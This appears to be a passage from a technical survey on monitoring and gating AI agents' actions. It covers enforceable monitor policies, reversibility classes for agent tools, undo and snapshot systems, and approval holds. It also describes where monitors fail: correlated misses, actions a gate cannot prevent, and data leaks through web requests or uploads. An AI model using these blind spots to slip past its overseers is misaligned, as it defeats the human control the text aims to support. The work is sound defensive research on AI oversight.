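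Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases only if situations that look the same to it always call for the same decision. In the example, the gate also needs the customer number. Choosing a small, sufficient set of information sources is computationally hard in general (NP-complete), even when every situation is already listed in a table. For an agent that can run arbitrary code, writing that table would be harder still. Alglave and Cousot leave the application's builder to supply the possible situations and the policy.

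### Past recovery but not yet harmful

An action can leave the system in a state that is recoverable, already harmful, or past recovery but not yet harmful. The car two feet from the wall in the first section was in the third kind of state.

Suppose the support agent publishes its software package with a password inside, and a stranger downloads it but nobody has used the password yet. A monitor that checks for signs of harm, such as strange logins or missing money, finds nothing, even though the company can't delete the stranger's copy.

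Whether a leak is past recovery depends on the backup, as it does for vehicles. If the company can change a leaked password before anyone uses it, the leak is still recoverable, and the margin is the time until the first misuse. If the password is built into thousands of devices that the company has already sold and cannot update, there is no margin left, even if no one has misused it yet. Leaked medical details are worse than either, because a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

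Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe how an ordinary software monitor can miss the point at which recovery becomes impossible. The monitor checks the record of events against a rule and reports that the rule is certain to hold from now on, that it is certain to fail, or that the outcome is still open. It reports failure only when no conceivable continuation of the record would satisfy the rule. But a physical system may reach a state where it can no longer produce any of the continuations that would satisfy the rule, even though they are still conceivable. The monitor then still reports the outcome as open, and by the time it reports failure, it is too late to recover.

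A vehicle can also reach a state past recovery, but it gets there continuously, so a monitor given the boundary of the recoverable set can detect the vehicle approaching it. An action that takes effect at once can jump from the middle of the recoverable set to a state past recovery. Monitoring after that can help the operator assess the damage and perhaps prompt some compensation, but it can't make recovery possible again.

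### Ten looks or one

Without an interval in which to correct a mistake, the monitor also has only one chance to catch it. Suppose a monitor catches a given mistake half the time on each look. If the mistake stays correctable for ten looks, and the looks are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With one look, the chance is 50%. The same monitor can therefore protect a vehicle very well but miss half of an agent's irreversible mistakes.

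The 0.1% figure depends heavily on the misses being independent. If the monitor misses a mistake for a reason that stays the same, such as a speedometer that always reads low, it will miss it on all ten looks. When misses are fully correlated, ten looks catch no more mistakes than one, and the miss rate stays at 50%.

Even partial correlation between looks makes repeated checking much less effective. Suppose one mistake in ten is of a kind the monitor can never detect, and it detects enough of the others to catch half of all mistakes on the first look. After ten looks, it has still missed about 10% of all mistakes, compared with about 0.1% if the looks were independent. Further looks hardly help, because nearly all the remaining mistakes are of the kind it cannot detect.

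Real vehicles probably fall between these cases. Successive readings come from the same sensors and software, so they are not independent. But the evidence changes as the vehicle moves. A camera that can't detect a pedestrian at 80 m may detect them at 40 m, and a small steering error causes a larger deviation the longer it lasts.

An operator could run a gate ten times on the same email, but each run would use the same text and might make the same mistake. Multiple checks are more useful if they use different evidence. For example, one check could look up the address in the customer database, another could search the text for other people's details, and a person could read the result.

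More checks also bring more false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of stopping a harmless action, and these errors are independent, ten checks stop almost 10% of harmless actions. A false alarm may make a car brake needlessly for a moment. At that rate, an office that sends thousands of emails a day would have to review hundreds of harmless ones.

### When waiting and refusing are safe

A gate has a large advantage over a vehicle's monitor because it usually has more time to check. A car keeps moving while its monitor calculates, so every extra tenth of a second reduces the safety margin. An email that the agent has written but not sent can usually wait, so the gate can take a minute to run a slow check or an hour to ask a person.

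The waiting time is useful only if the check still applies when the action goes ahead. In Alglave and Cousot's running example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record remains in the agent's context (the text that the language model works from), but it applies to the earlier draft. Before submitting, the agent has to check the new draft and confirm that it still has permission to submit. The same problem would arise if a customer changed her address while an email waited an hour for approval. The gate needs a final, quick comparison at the commit point, or some way to prevent changes while the action waits.

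The second part of the advantage is that the gate can block the action. An agent's backup can often be to do nothing, which needs no equipment, whereas a car's backup needs working brakes, enough road and a proof that the two are sufficient. If the support agent never sends its explanation, the customer is annoyed, but nobody's private details are disclosed. The gate can therefore block an action when its check is inconclusive, in many cases where a vehicle's monitor would have to find a manoeuvre.

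Refusal has to pass the same test as any other backup, though. It is safe only if the system can stay in its present state without coming to harm, which isn't always possible.

Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts from an old database to a new one in batches, deleting each batch from the old database after copying it. Halfway through, the gate refuses the next batch because something about it looks wrong. Half the customers are now in each database, and a billing program that reads only the old one can't find thousands of them. Like the car that stopped on the railway line, the agent can go forward or back, but either direction requires more actions, which the gate also has to approve. The safe time to refuse was before the first batch. After that, the gate needs an approved way to finish or reverse the migration at every step, just as the gatekeeper algorithm needs a tested escape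 at the end of every plan.

An urgent alert fails the test more directly. Suppose an agent reads the gas sensors in a factory and has to warn the staff of a leak. The gas keeps spreading while the gate holds the warning for a person to approve. The d/L bound applies again, with L now the speed at which the gas spreads, and the delay uses up the margin. A false alarm by the gate would stop a correct warning and could kill someone, while a needless evacuation would lose an afternoon's work. When the gate's check is inconclusive, the sensible fallback is probably to send the warning.

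Refusal is therefore a good default for non-urgent messages, payments and publications. An operator has to work out a specific fallback for tasks that are dangerous to leave half done and for actions meant to prevent harm.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have studied since the 1990s which rules a monitor could enforce even in principle. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a program's steps and can do only one thing, which is to terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. He shows that any rule such a monitor can enforce must meet three requirements:

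1. The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The program might stop before that step, so the monitor can't give it the benefit of the doubt.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind, called *safety properties*, state that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this by tracking only whether the program has read a file. An operator could use a similar rule to stop the support agent from emailing anyone after it has opened a customer's payment details.

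That rule would also block many harmless emails. The operator would presumably prefer a rule that the emails reveal nothing about the payment details, but this fails the first requirement. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which can mean more false alarms.

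The second requirement is a problem for the migration. Partway through, the migration breaks a rule that every customer's records must be in one place, and it satisfies the rule again at the end. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to forbid the first step, even if the whole migration would have succeeded. In Schneider's commercial version of this problem, a monitor can ensure that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Halting the seller after payment obeys the rule, but the customer doesn't receive the service.

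*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses more powerful monitors, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones as well as terminate the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), the monitor holds back all the program's actions while the program continues as if each had gone ahead, and releases them when the whole sequence has become valid. The paper proves that, for programs that may run forever, this method can enforce every reasonable safety property and also rules about transactions that are invalid halfway through and valid at the end, such as the rule for the migration.

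Even in theory, the monitor can release actions only when everything so far is valid. If a company always starts a new migration before the last one has finished, that may never happen, and the monitor would hold everything back forever.

The more important limit, which Ligatti and colleagues point out, is that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should not have gone out. There is no reply unless the email is really sent. Their method works by holding effects back, so it stops working at the first action whose result the program needs from somebody else. Agents take such actions constantly, because much of their work is asking another system for something and then acting on the answer.

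Other events are beyond a monitor's control from the beginning. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A tick of the clock is their standard example of the second. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three units of time.

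A monitor can enforce the first rule by blocking logins until enough time has passed, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop the clock. It can't enforce the second, because if the system has delivered nothing by the end of the third unit, the next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can neither delay the tick nor make the delivery. Schneider had made the same observation about deadlines and added that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps instead of seconds, since it can stop the program from taking steps.

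The gas warning must go out within seconds. A gate that can only approve or refuse actions cannot guarantee this, however accurate its decisions are. It would need to be able to issue the warning itself.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) combines these ideas by sorting actions according to what the monitor can do about them.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
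|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

Schneider's theory treats every action as suppressible, while Ligatti and colleagues treat every action as controllable. Basin and colleagues allow both suppressible and observable actions. Most gates for agents resemble Schneider's monitors, because they can stop a call but can't make a better one. The classification depends on the installation as well as the action. For example, a monitor might be unable to insert a warning only because it has no password for the messaging system. An operator could fix that by giving it the password and a prewritten warning.

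Basin and colleagues also show that a computer can decide whether a monitor could enforce a given rule, if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check that rule. This can take a great deal of computation, and no general method exists for some more complex classes of rules. In simple cases, an operator could still find out before deployment that a rule such as the delivery deadline is unenforceable.

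All of these results assume that the monitor can detect a violation. Schneider warns that this is harder than it looks even for "no sending after reading", because the rule has to cover every way a program can send a message, and some of them may be obscure. An agent that can run code could send data through a web request, a file upload or a comment on a public page. The rule "don't email the wrong customer" is also a safety property, but a halting monitor could enforce it only if it could identify the wrong customer.

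### Shields for discrete actions

In research on learned policies, a *shield* is a filter that tests each action before it takes effect. It blocks or replaces any action after which it could no longer guarantee safety.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge for each square it crosses, and must never run out of charge away from its charger. The recoverable set contains every state in which the remaining charge is at least the distance to the charger. If the robot has 10 units of charge and is 6 squares away, it can safely move one square further, which leaves it with 9 units at 7 squares. A second move leaves it with 8 units at 8 squares. The shield would block a third move, which would leave the robot with 7 units of charge and 9 squares to cross.

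Each move in this example is a discrete jump, so the shield can check it only once, before it happens. The robot is still safe because the shield uses an exact model of what every move does. Discrete actions are manageable when such a model is complete and correct.

Abate and colleagues build a more general filter of this kind for machines whose controllers issue one command per time step. Like Black-Box Simplex, it keeps a tested plan in reserve, but here the primary controller has to supply each new plan by sending the filter its next planned commands. A plan passes if it brings the machine back to a region that the backup can handle. If a plan fails, the machine follows the stored plan back to that region, and the backup stays in control from then on. The primary controller can therefore take the machine outside the region, as long as it first supplies a plan that returns there.

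The filter also keeps track of past events, so whether it allows a command can depend on them. For example, it can require a machine to complete its tasks in a certain order or return to a certain place at regular intervals. Agents also need rules like this, such as the limit of one refund per charge.

The simulation does not carry over easily to AI agents. Abate and colleagues assume an equation that gives the machine's next state for every command, with at most a bounded disturbance. A bank might be able to write such an equation for a refund, because a refund changes two balances by a known amount. Nobody has one for an email or newly written code, so a gate has to estimate the effect, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

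### Physical jumps and digital flows

Many physical actions also have a commit point. An insulin pump delivers a hormone that lowers a diabetic patient's blood sugar. Once a dose is in the body, the pump can't remove it, and switching the pump off prevents only further doses. Blood sugar falls over the following hours, which leaves time to act after a mistaken dose, but the pump can't correct the mistake. The patient has to eat sugar, or someone has to give a drug that raises blood sugar, so recovery depends on who notices the overdose and what they have at hand. A pump can reduce the danger by giving very small doses every few minutes and reading a glucose sensor between them.

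A drone that drops a package leaves less room for correction. From a height of 20 m, the package takes about two seconds to reach the ground. The d/L bound is correct here, since nobody can be hurt before the package arrives. But a monitor cannot use those two seconds, because the drone's motors and brakes no longer act on the package once it is released. The drone therefore needs a gate before the release, just as an agent needs one before sending an email.

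Some digital actions, by contrast, take time, like a car's motion, and can be interrupted partway. An agent that copies a terabyte of customer records to an outside server at 100 megabytes per second needs nearly three hours. If a monitor detects the transfer after a minute and cuts the connection, 6 gigabytes will have leaked, less than 1% of the data. Those records can't be recovered, and the harm may still be serious if the agent sent the most sensitive ones first. A password sent over the same connection would leak within the first second.

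## Which actions of AI agents cannot be undone?

Database engineers had to answer this question long before AI agents existed. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. If something fails halfway, the database has to reverse the changes it has already made. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds:

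- **Unprotected** actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no reversal.
- **Protected** actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones that the system can reverse and must reverse if the transaction fails. It keeps a log of old and new values for this purpose.
- **Real** actions are ones that nobody can reverse. Gray's examples include operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

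Gray illustrates the limits of a log with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string as he searched the Labyrinth. He could retrace his steps by following the string, but this did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

Once a real action has happened, people can only compensate for it. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, counts messages that leave the database system as real actions, which would include the support agent's email. Compensation can amount to very little. In Lindsay's example of firing a missile, it might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

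The same action can be reversible for one party and final for another. Gray describes a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. The customer sees the trip as a single transaction that cancelling should undo, but for the airline the booking was complete as soon as the travel agent made it. The travel agent therefore can't erase the booking and has to request a cancellation, which is a new transaction. Any classification of actions has to specify who would undo each action and what they can change.

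### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes according to what recovery would take.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to a result the operator accepts as equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
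| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without authorization |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, physical objects and the availability of a service. R4 matches the definition of an irreversible action in the first section.

The classes describe how hard it is to undo a call that succeeds as requested. If the support agent asks for a refund of $500 instead of $50 and the payment system sends $500, the tool has worked correctly, and the class describes how hard it would be to get the money back.

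A call belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A system can easily meet one condition and fail the others. For example, an audit log may contain every old value in a customer database, but the agent may still lack permission to restore them, and restoring them wouldn't undo what a customer has already read.

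An action's class does not measure how serious a mistake would be. Deleting the only copy of last week's lunch menu is irreversible but unimportant. Sending a company's payroll to the wrong account may be compensable, but employees could miss their rent before they are paid. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also treats an action's stakes and its reversibility as separate reasons for closer monitoring.

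### Classifying the support agent's actions

Applied to the support agent's afternoon, these criteria give roughly the following classes.

| Action | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the shared notes | R1, if there is a saved copy | R3 if a colleague has since rewritten the same lines |
| Correcting the subscription row | R1, if the old value is saved | R2 if the billing program has already charged the wrong price |
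| Issuing the refund | R2, if the company can recover an overpayment at a known cost | R3 if it needs the customer or a bank to cooperate |
| Emailing the customer | R4 | R1 if the agent only saves a draft |
| Publishing the package | R4 | R1 if it goes to a private test server |

The last two rows show how much a call's class can depend on its arguments. The same tool can publish to a public site or a private server, and the calls differ only in their destination. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each tool by its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for narrowly defined arguments. An unrecognized call goes into R4.

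These rules have to identify calls known to be safe. Checking that a call contains no dangerous word isn't enough. For instance, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

The subscription row shows what the operator can contribute. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, a general tool for writing to a database is in R4, because a call might overwrite values that nobody has saved. An operator can declare that its system saves the old row before each change, which could lower the call to R1. Before the call runs, the system must confirm that it has saved the row. If the save fails, the call returns to R4.

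An action that can be undone at first may become irreversible later. A mistake in troubleshooting notes is easy to correct in the first minute, but an hour later a colleague may have built on it, or support staff may have read the wrong instructions to a customer. Any classification made before the agent acts is therefore partly a prediction of how soon someone will notice a mistake and what other people will have done by then.

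An action's classification can also depend on what the agent has already done. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once the agent has read data in a session, any later call that could send data out moves to R4, unless the operator has approved every destination in advance. For example, a web request that was harmless before the agent opened a customer's file might afterwards send out her details.

### A registry of 536 tools

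Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They had 150 of the ratings reviewed. The table shows how often the class given in the review matched the one in the registry.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Same class in both |
|---|---|---|---|
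| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 |

Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that do more, over half are in R4, which means nobody can reverse their effects. An agent that can change anything is therefore quite likely to have at least one such tool.

The review produced 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. For the remaining two tools, the reviewer found too little evidence to decide. Most matches were at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, where 58 of 68 ratings agreed, compared with 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. The review included every R1 and R2 tool but only a sample from the large classes, which lowered the overall match rate. If the rate for each class held throughout the registry, about 74% of all labels would match.

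The result for R1 is the most worrying because R1 is the highest class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change things without asking. The review kept only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 in that class and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change.

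None of this measures accuracy. The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi was also the reviewer, and he approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion wrongly put a browser search tool in R0 because it didn't account for an option that writes the results to a file. Independent reviewers might agree more or less often.

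MCP also lets developers mark their own tools as read-only, destructive, or able to interact with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. At an approval threshold of R2, using the marks instead of the registry would remove the need for approval from 20 tools and add it to 41. Part of the difference is unavoidable because the marks cannot show that an action is compensable.

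### Testing the undo

A label of R1 or R2 is a claim that a particular recovery will work, and experiments can test that claim. Waghmare and Sufi tested such claims on files, the version-control program Git, the small database SQLite and three web browsers.

In the file tests, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a colleague edited it afterwards. The experimenters then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

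- Restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original file, but erased the colleague's later work whenever there was any.
- Restoring the copy only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit protected the colleague's work, but left the agent's mistake in place.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to resolve.

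All four versions of the test file gave the same results. In SQLite, undoing a change also destroyed later work. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change returned the database to its starting state, but erased the new row.

Gray raised this problem in 1981 and described a partial solution for sums, which is to log the change instead of the old value. Suppose an agent mistakenly adds $50 to a balance of $100, and a colleague then adds $20, bringing it to $170. Restoring the old value of $100 would lose the colleague's $20, but subtracting $50 leaves the correct $120. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far this method would generalize. The method offers no obvious help when two people edit the same sentence.

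The Git tests produced two further failures. Git records changes in steps called commits, and the registry puts making a commit in R1 because Git has a documented command to reverse it. The command worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's, because it goes back one step from the end of the branch.

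SQLite's ROLLBACK command could not undo the agent's change because the tool had already made it permanent before returning a result. A reverse update using saved values worked, and it did not overwrite the row if someone else had changed it since.

In the browser tests, the experimenters typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and then reopened it to try to recover the text. This restored text in an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor (one with formatting) was lost in all three. A page that saved every keystroke locally lost nothing in any of them. Closing a tab is therefore reversible in some cases and not in others, and an agent that sees only the tool's name can't know whether it is about to delete someone's work. The browsers differed in settings and in how the experimenters operated them, so the results don't show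 that Safari itself was the cause.

These tests can disprove a claim that an undo always works, as the Git test did. They don't measure how often undo works in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims and used small artificial files and databases. Later edits came one at a time and never during the recovery. No outsider saw any of the changes, so the tests did not cover the third condition for restoration.

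### A different view of the sent email

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify actions for a different purpose. They ask how much of its finished work an agent can adapt when a user changes her request while the agent is still working. Their four classes, idempotent (by which they mean that the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible, correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. They have no equivalent of R3, so an action that only a bank or another person could reverse has to count as either compensable or irreversible.

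They classify a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Partnership on AI lists sending communications, starting financial transactions, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible, without distinguishing files with backups from those without.

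The classifications disagree about email mainly because they are based on different kinds of mistake. In one of Zhai and colleagues' test cases, the agent has already emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue. A second email can correct the plan, but it could not undo the disclosure if the first had contained another customer's medical details. An agent can make both kinds of mistake with an email tool, so R4 seems the safer default label for a gate that has not examined the message.

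Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, no planning method can avoid having to compensate for it. They also prove that if the conflicting action is irreversible, the new request cannot be fully satisfied. Both results follow directly from the definitions of the classes, so their practical value depends on classifying each action correctly.

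In the main experiment, a language model did simulated office tasks, and a separate copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was harmless or reversible, an agent that went back to the earliest conflicting step scored 3.70, while one that had known the final request from the start scored 3.89. When some tools were compensable or irreversible, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points. This fits the claim that such actions make it harder to adapt, although the gap didn't grow steadily with the share of those tools. Nobody received the simulated emails, so the experiment could test whether the agent sent a suitable correction but not whether the correction would have worked.

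Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. From this they derive a minimum for the share of actions in a run that are compensable or irreversible, which for a ratio of 0.75 is a quarter on average. That would follow if agents used all their tools equally often, but they don't. An agent with four tools, one of which sends email, might search files ninety-nine times and send one message. Its reversibility ratio is 0.75, but only 1% of its actions are compensable or irreversible.

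### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common irreversible actions are from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which would be R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme and compensable in Zhai and colleagues'.

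This figure is compatible with the 21.5% of registry tools in R4, because the registry counts each tool once, no matter how often agents use it. The two figures also cover different collections of tools and use different definitions of "irreversible", so their ratio would be meaningless.

Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. An agent that makes 100 calls in a task would take 0.8 irreversible actions on average. If every call were equally and independently likely to be irreversible, about 55% of such tasks would include at least one. In practice, irreversible actions are probably more concentrated, with none in many programming tasks and several in an afternoon of customer support.

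The mix of work in the sample probably lowers the figure. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits. An agent that sends a single important email contributes only one call. The figure could be much higher among agents that handle sales or payments.

Claude's judgements may overstate or understate the number of irreversible actions. Claude could not tell whether a call happened in real use or in a test, so some of the "irreversible" payments may have moved no money. It also could not see the customer's wider system. If saving a file automatically publishes it on a website, a call that looks like a reversible edit may be an irreversible disclosure. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented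 its staff from reading the customers' calls. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when agents were starting to spread beyond programming.

### Why disclosure is the hardest case

Deleted data may be recoverable from a backup, and a bank may return a mistaken payment. But when an agent discloses information, the operator cannot make the people who read the message forget it, and may not even know how many people have read it.

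Compensation works better for false information than for true information. If the support agent tells a customer the wrong opening hours, a second message can correct the error, provided she reads it before making the trip. If the agent sends her another customer's address, no further message can remove it from her memory. The address also stays useful to whoever has it, whereas the company may be able to change a leaked password.

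Disclosure can also be hard to recognize in advance, because some tools that seem only to read can send information too. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to somebody else's server, and that address can contain a customer's name. Developers' marks are an unreliable guide to such risks. Of the 98 tools in R4 for which Waghmare and Sufi could make the comparison, developers had marked ten as read-only.

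It is also unclear which disclosures should count. Suppose an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, which automatically notifies a client. The agent can move the meeting back, but the client has already seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi disregard the incidental notification and classify such a call by whether the agent can restore the calendar. This keeps edits to almost every shared document out of R4, but it fits poorly with their condition that no outsider may have seen the change. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. The exception is probably harmless for a moved meeting, but it would be harder to defend if the notification included a meeting title that named a patient.

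Databases have a related problem when one transaction reads another's unfinished changes. Gray explains that undoing the transaction that made the changes then requires undoing the one that read them, which is impossible if the latter has already committed. Databases prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. An agent can similarly keep an email hidden while it is a draft, but sending it reveals it to the recipient.

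## Can undo, delay and staging restore the missing time?

While an email sits in a drafts folder, someone still has time to find a mistake in it. Operators can provide similar time for many other actions. *Restoration* returns a system to an earlier state from a snapshot. *Compensation* offsets a completed step with a further one. *Withholding* lets the agent keep working but delays its effects on the outside world. These methods help only if someone notices the mistake and acts before the time runs out.

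### How long a hold has to last

Suppose the support agent's emails wait in an outbox for W seconds and then go out unless someone cancels them. To stop a wrong email, a person or a program has to detect the mistake, decide to cancel, and complete the cancellation. The hold is therefore long enough only if

W > t_detect + t_decide + t_cancel

This is the counterpart of the car's braking threshold, with seconds in place of metres.

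If the outbox holds an email for 30 seconds, an automatic check that takes 5 seconds to read the email and 1 second to remove it has 24 seconds to spare. A reviewer who opens the outbox after 20 minutes is too late, because the email left 19.5 minutes earlier.

A hold equal to a reviewer's average delay isn't long enough either. Suppose she takes 20 minutes on average to notice a mistake and, until she does, is equally likely to notice it in each minute. If deciding and cancelling take almost no time, a hold of W minutes stops a fraction 1 − e^(−W/20) of the mistakes. That is 2.5% for a 30-second hold, 63% for 20 minutes and 95% for an hour.

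Cancellation time is easy to overlook. A stop button may halt the agent without recalling an email that has already gone from the outbox to the mail server. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes SoundGate, a tool that measures whether stopping an agent also suppresses its outward effects. It also repairs the cases where stopping the agent doesn't suppress them.

Detection is probably the longest of the three delays. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 30-minute run, that gap would be about 20 minutes, so a short hold would expire long before anyone saw the symptom.

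Earlier detection was often possible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A check that read this evidence could have worked with a much shorter hold. The figures are only a rough guide for emails and payments, since 88 of the runs came from question-answering benchmarks and a language model annotated the runs.

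The operator also has to choose what happens when the hold ends without an answer. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a security design for agents that, by default, treats a request for human approval as refused if nobody answers within 300 seconds. The reviewer who arrives after 20 minutes then finds the email unsent. Under this default her lateness causes false alarms, because harmless emails don't go out either, whereas it would cause misses if silence meant approval. For the gas-leak warning in the factory, silence should mean approval.

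A reviewer can also correct a held action instead of cancelling it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. With an email held in the outbox, a reviewer might narrow the action by removing one recipient, or modify it by deleting a paragraph.

### Restoring a saved state

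If an operator can reliably undo an agent's actions, people can check the results instead of the plans. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal of this kind, argues that a person can often judge what an action has done more easily than the code that would do it. Its software lets an agent act, shows the user the outcome and offers an undo where one exists. For instance, it could keep a local copy of an email so that the user can undo its deletion. The paper suggests grouping actions and saving the state only at chosen points, because saving every state takes memory and computing time.

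In Patil and colleagues' running example, a user asks an assistant to email the boss, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. They acknowledge that undo can't fix this, because nobody can unsend an email after some time has passed. They fall back on limiting what the agent may do, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. They also count deleting a message in Slack, a workplace chat program, as an undo, but deletion undoes the message only if nobody has read it.

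Restoration works much better for files on the operator's own machines, and it now takes little time or storage. Copying a 100-gigabyte disk at 1 gigabyte per second would take 100 seconds, which is too long to repeat before every tool call. *Copy-on-write* storage avoids this by marking the existing blocks as ones to keep when it takes a snapshot, without copying any data. If the agent later changes a block, the storage system writes the new version elsewhere and leaves the old one in place. An agent that changes 50 megabytes between two snapshots therefore uses roughly 50 megabytes of extra space, and the system restores the disk by pointing back to the old blocks.

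Running programs keep state in memory as well as in files. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines copy-on-write storage with checkpoints that record only the memory those programs have changed since the last checkpoint. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the machine. To take a snapshot, the system waits for calls in progress to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves files and memory together, and records how far the agent has got in its calls to remote services. It can do much of this while the agent waits for the language model's next response.

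Guo and colleagues recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with and without snapshots. They also tested a simpler system that exports a full copy of the running programs each time.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | 9 | 1% | 20% |
| Software build and configuration | 16 | Under 3% | 59% |
| Database management | 50 | 3% | Not compared |

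These are small tests by the system's developers, but they suggest that overhead is no longer a good reason to let an agent change local files without a snapshot. They don't measure how often a restore would repair a real mistake, because the experimenters chose when to restore and nobody had to notice an error first.

Snapshots expire, so the window inequality applies to them too. PARALLAX saves a file's contents before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and by default keeps 100 snapshots for 30 days. If it deletes the oldest snapshot as soon as either limit is reached, an agent that makes one destructive change every 20 seconds will lose its first snapshot after about 33 minutes. Snapshots last the full 30 days only if the agent makes no more than about three such changes a day. A user who discovers the next morning that a busy agent has overwritten the wrong file may find no snapshot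 of it left. Fokou reports that PARALLAX blocked 98.9% of 280 attack cases under its default settings, but that result measures its checks before execution, not its ability to recover files.

Restoring the state may also leave the cause of the mistake in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. If the support agent treats its two customers called Garcia as one person, restoring the database won't stop it from changing the wrong row a second time.

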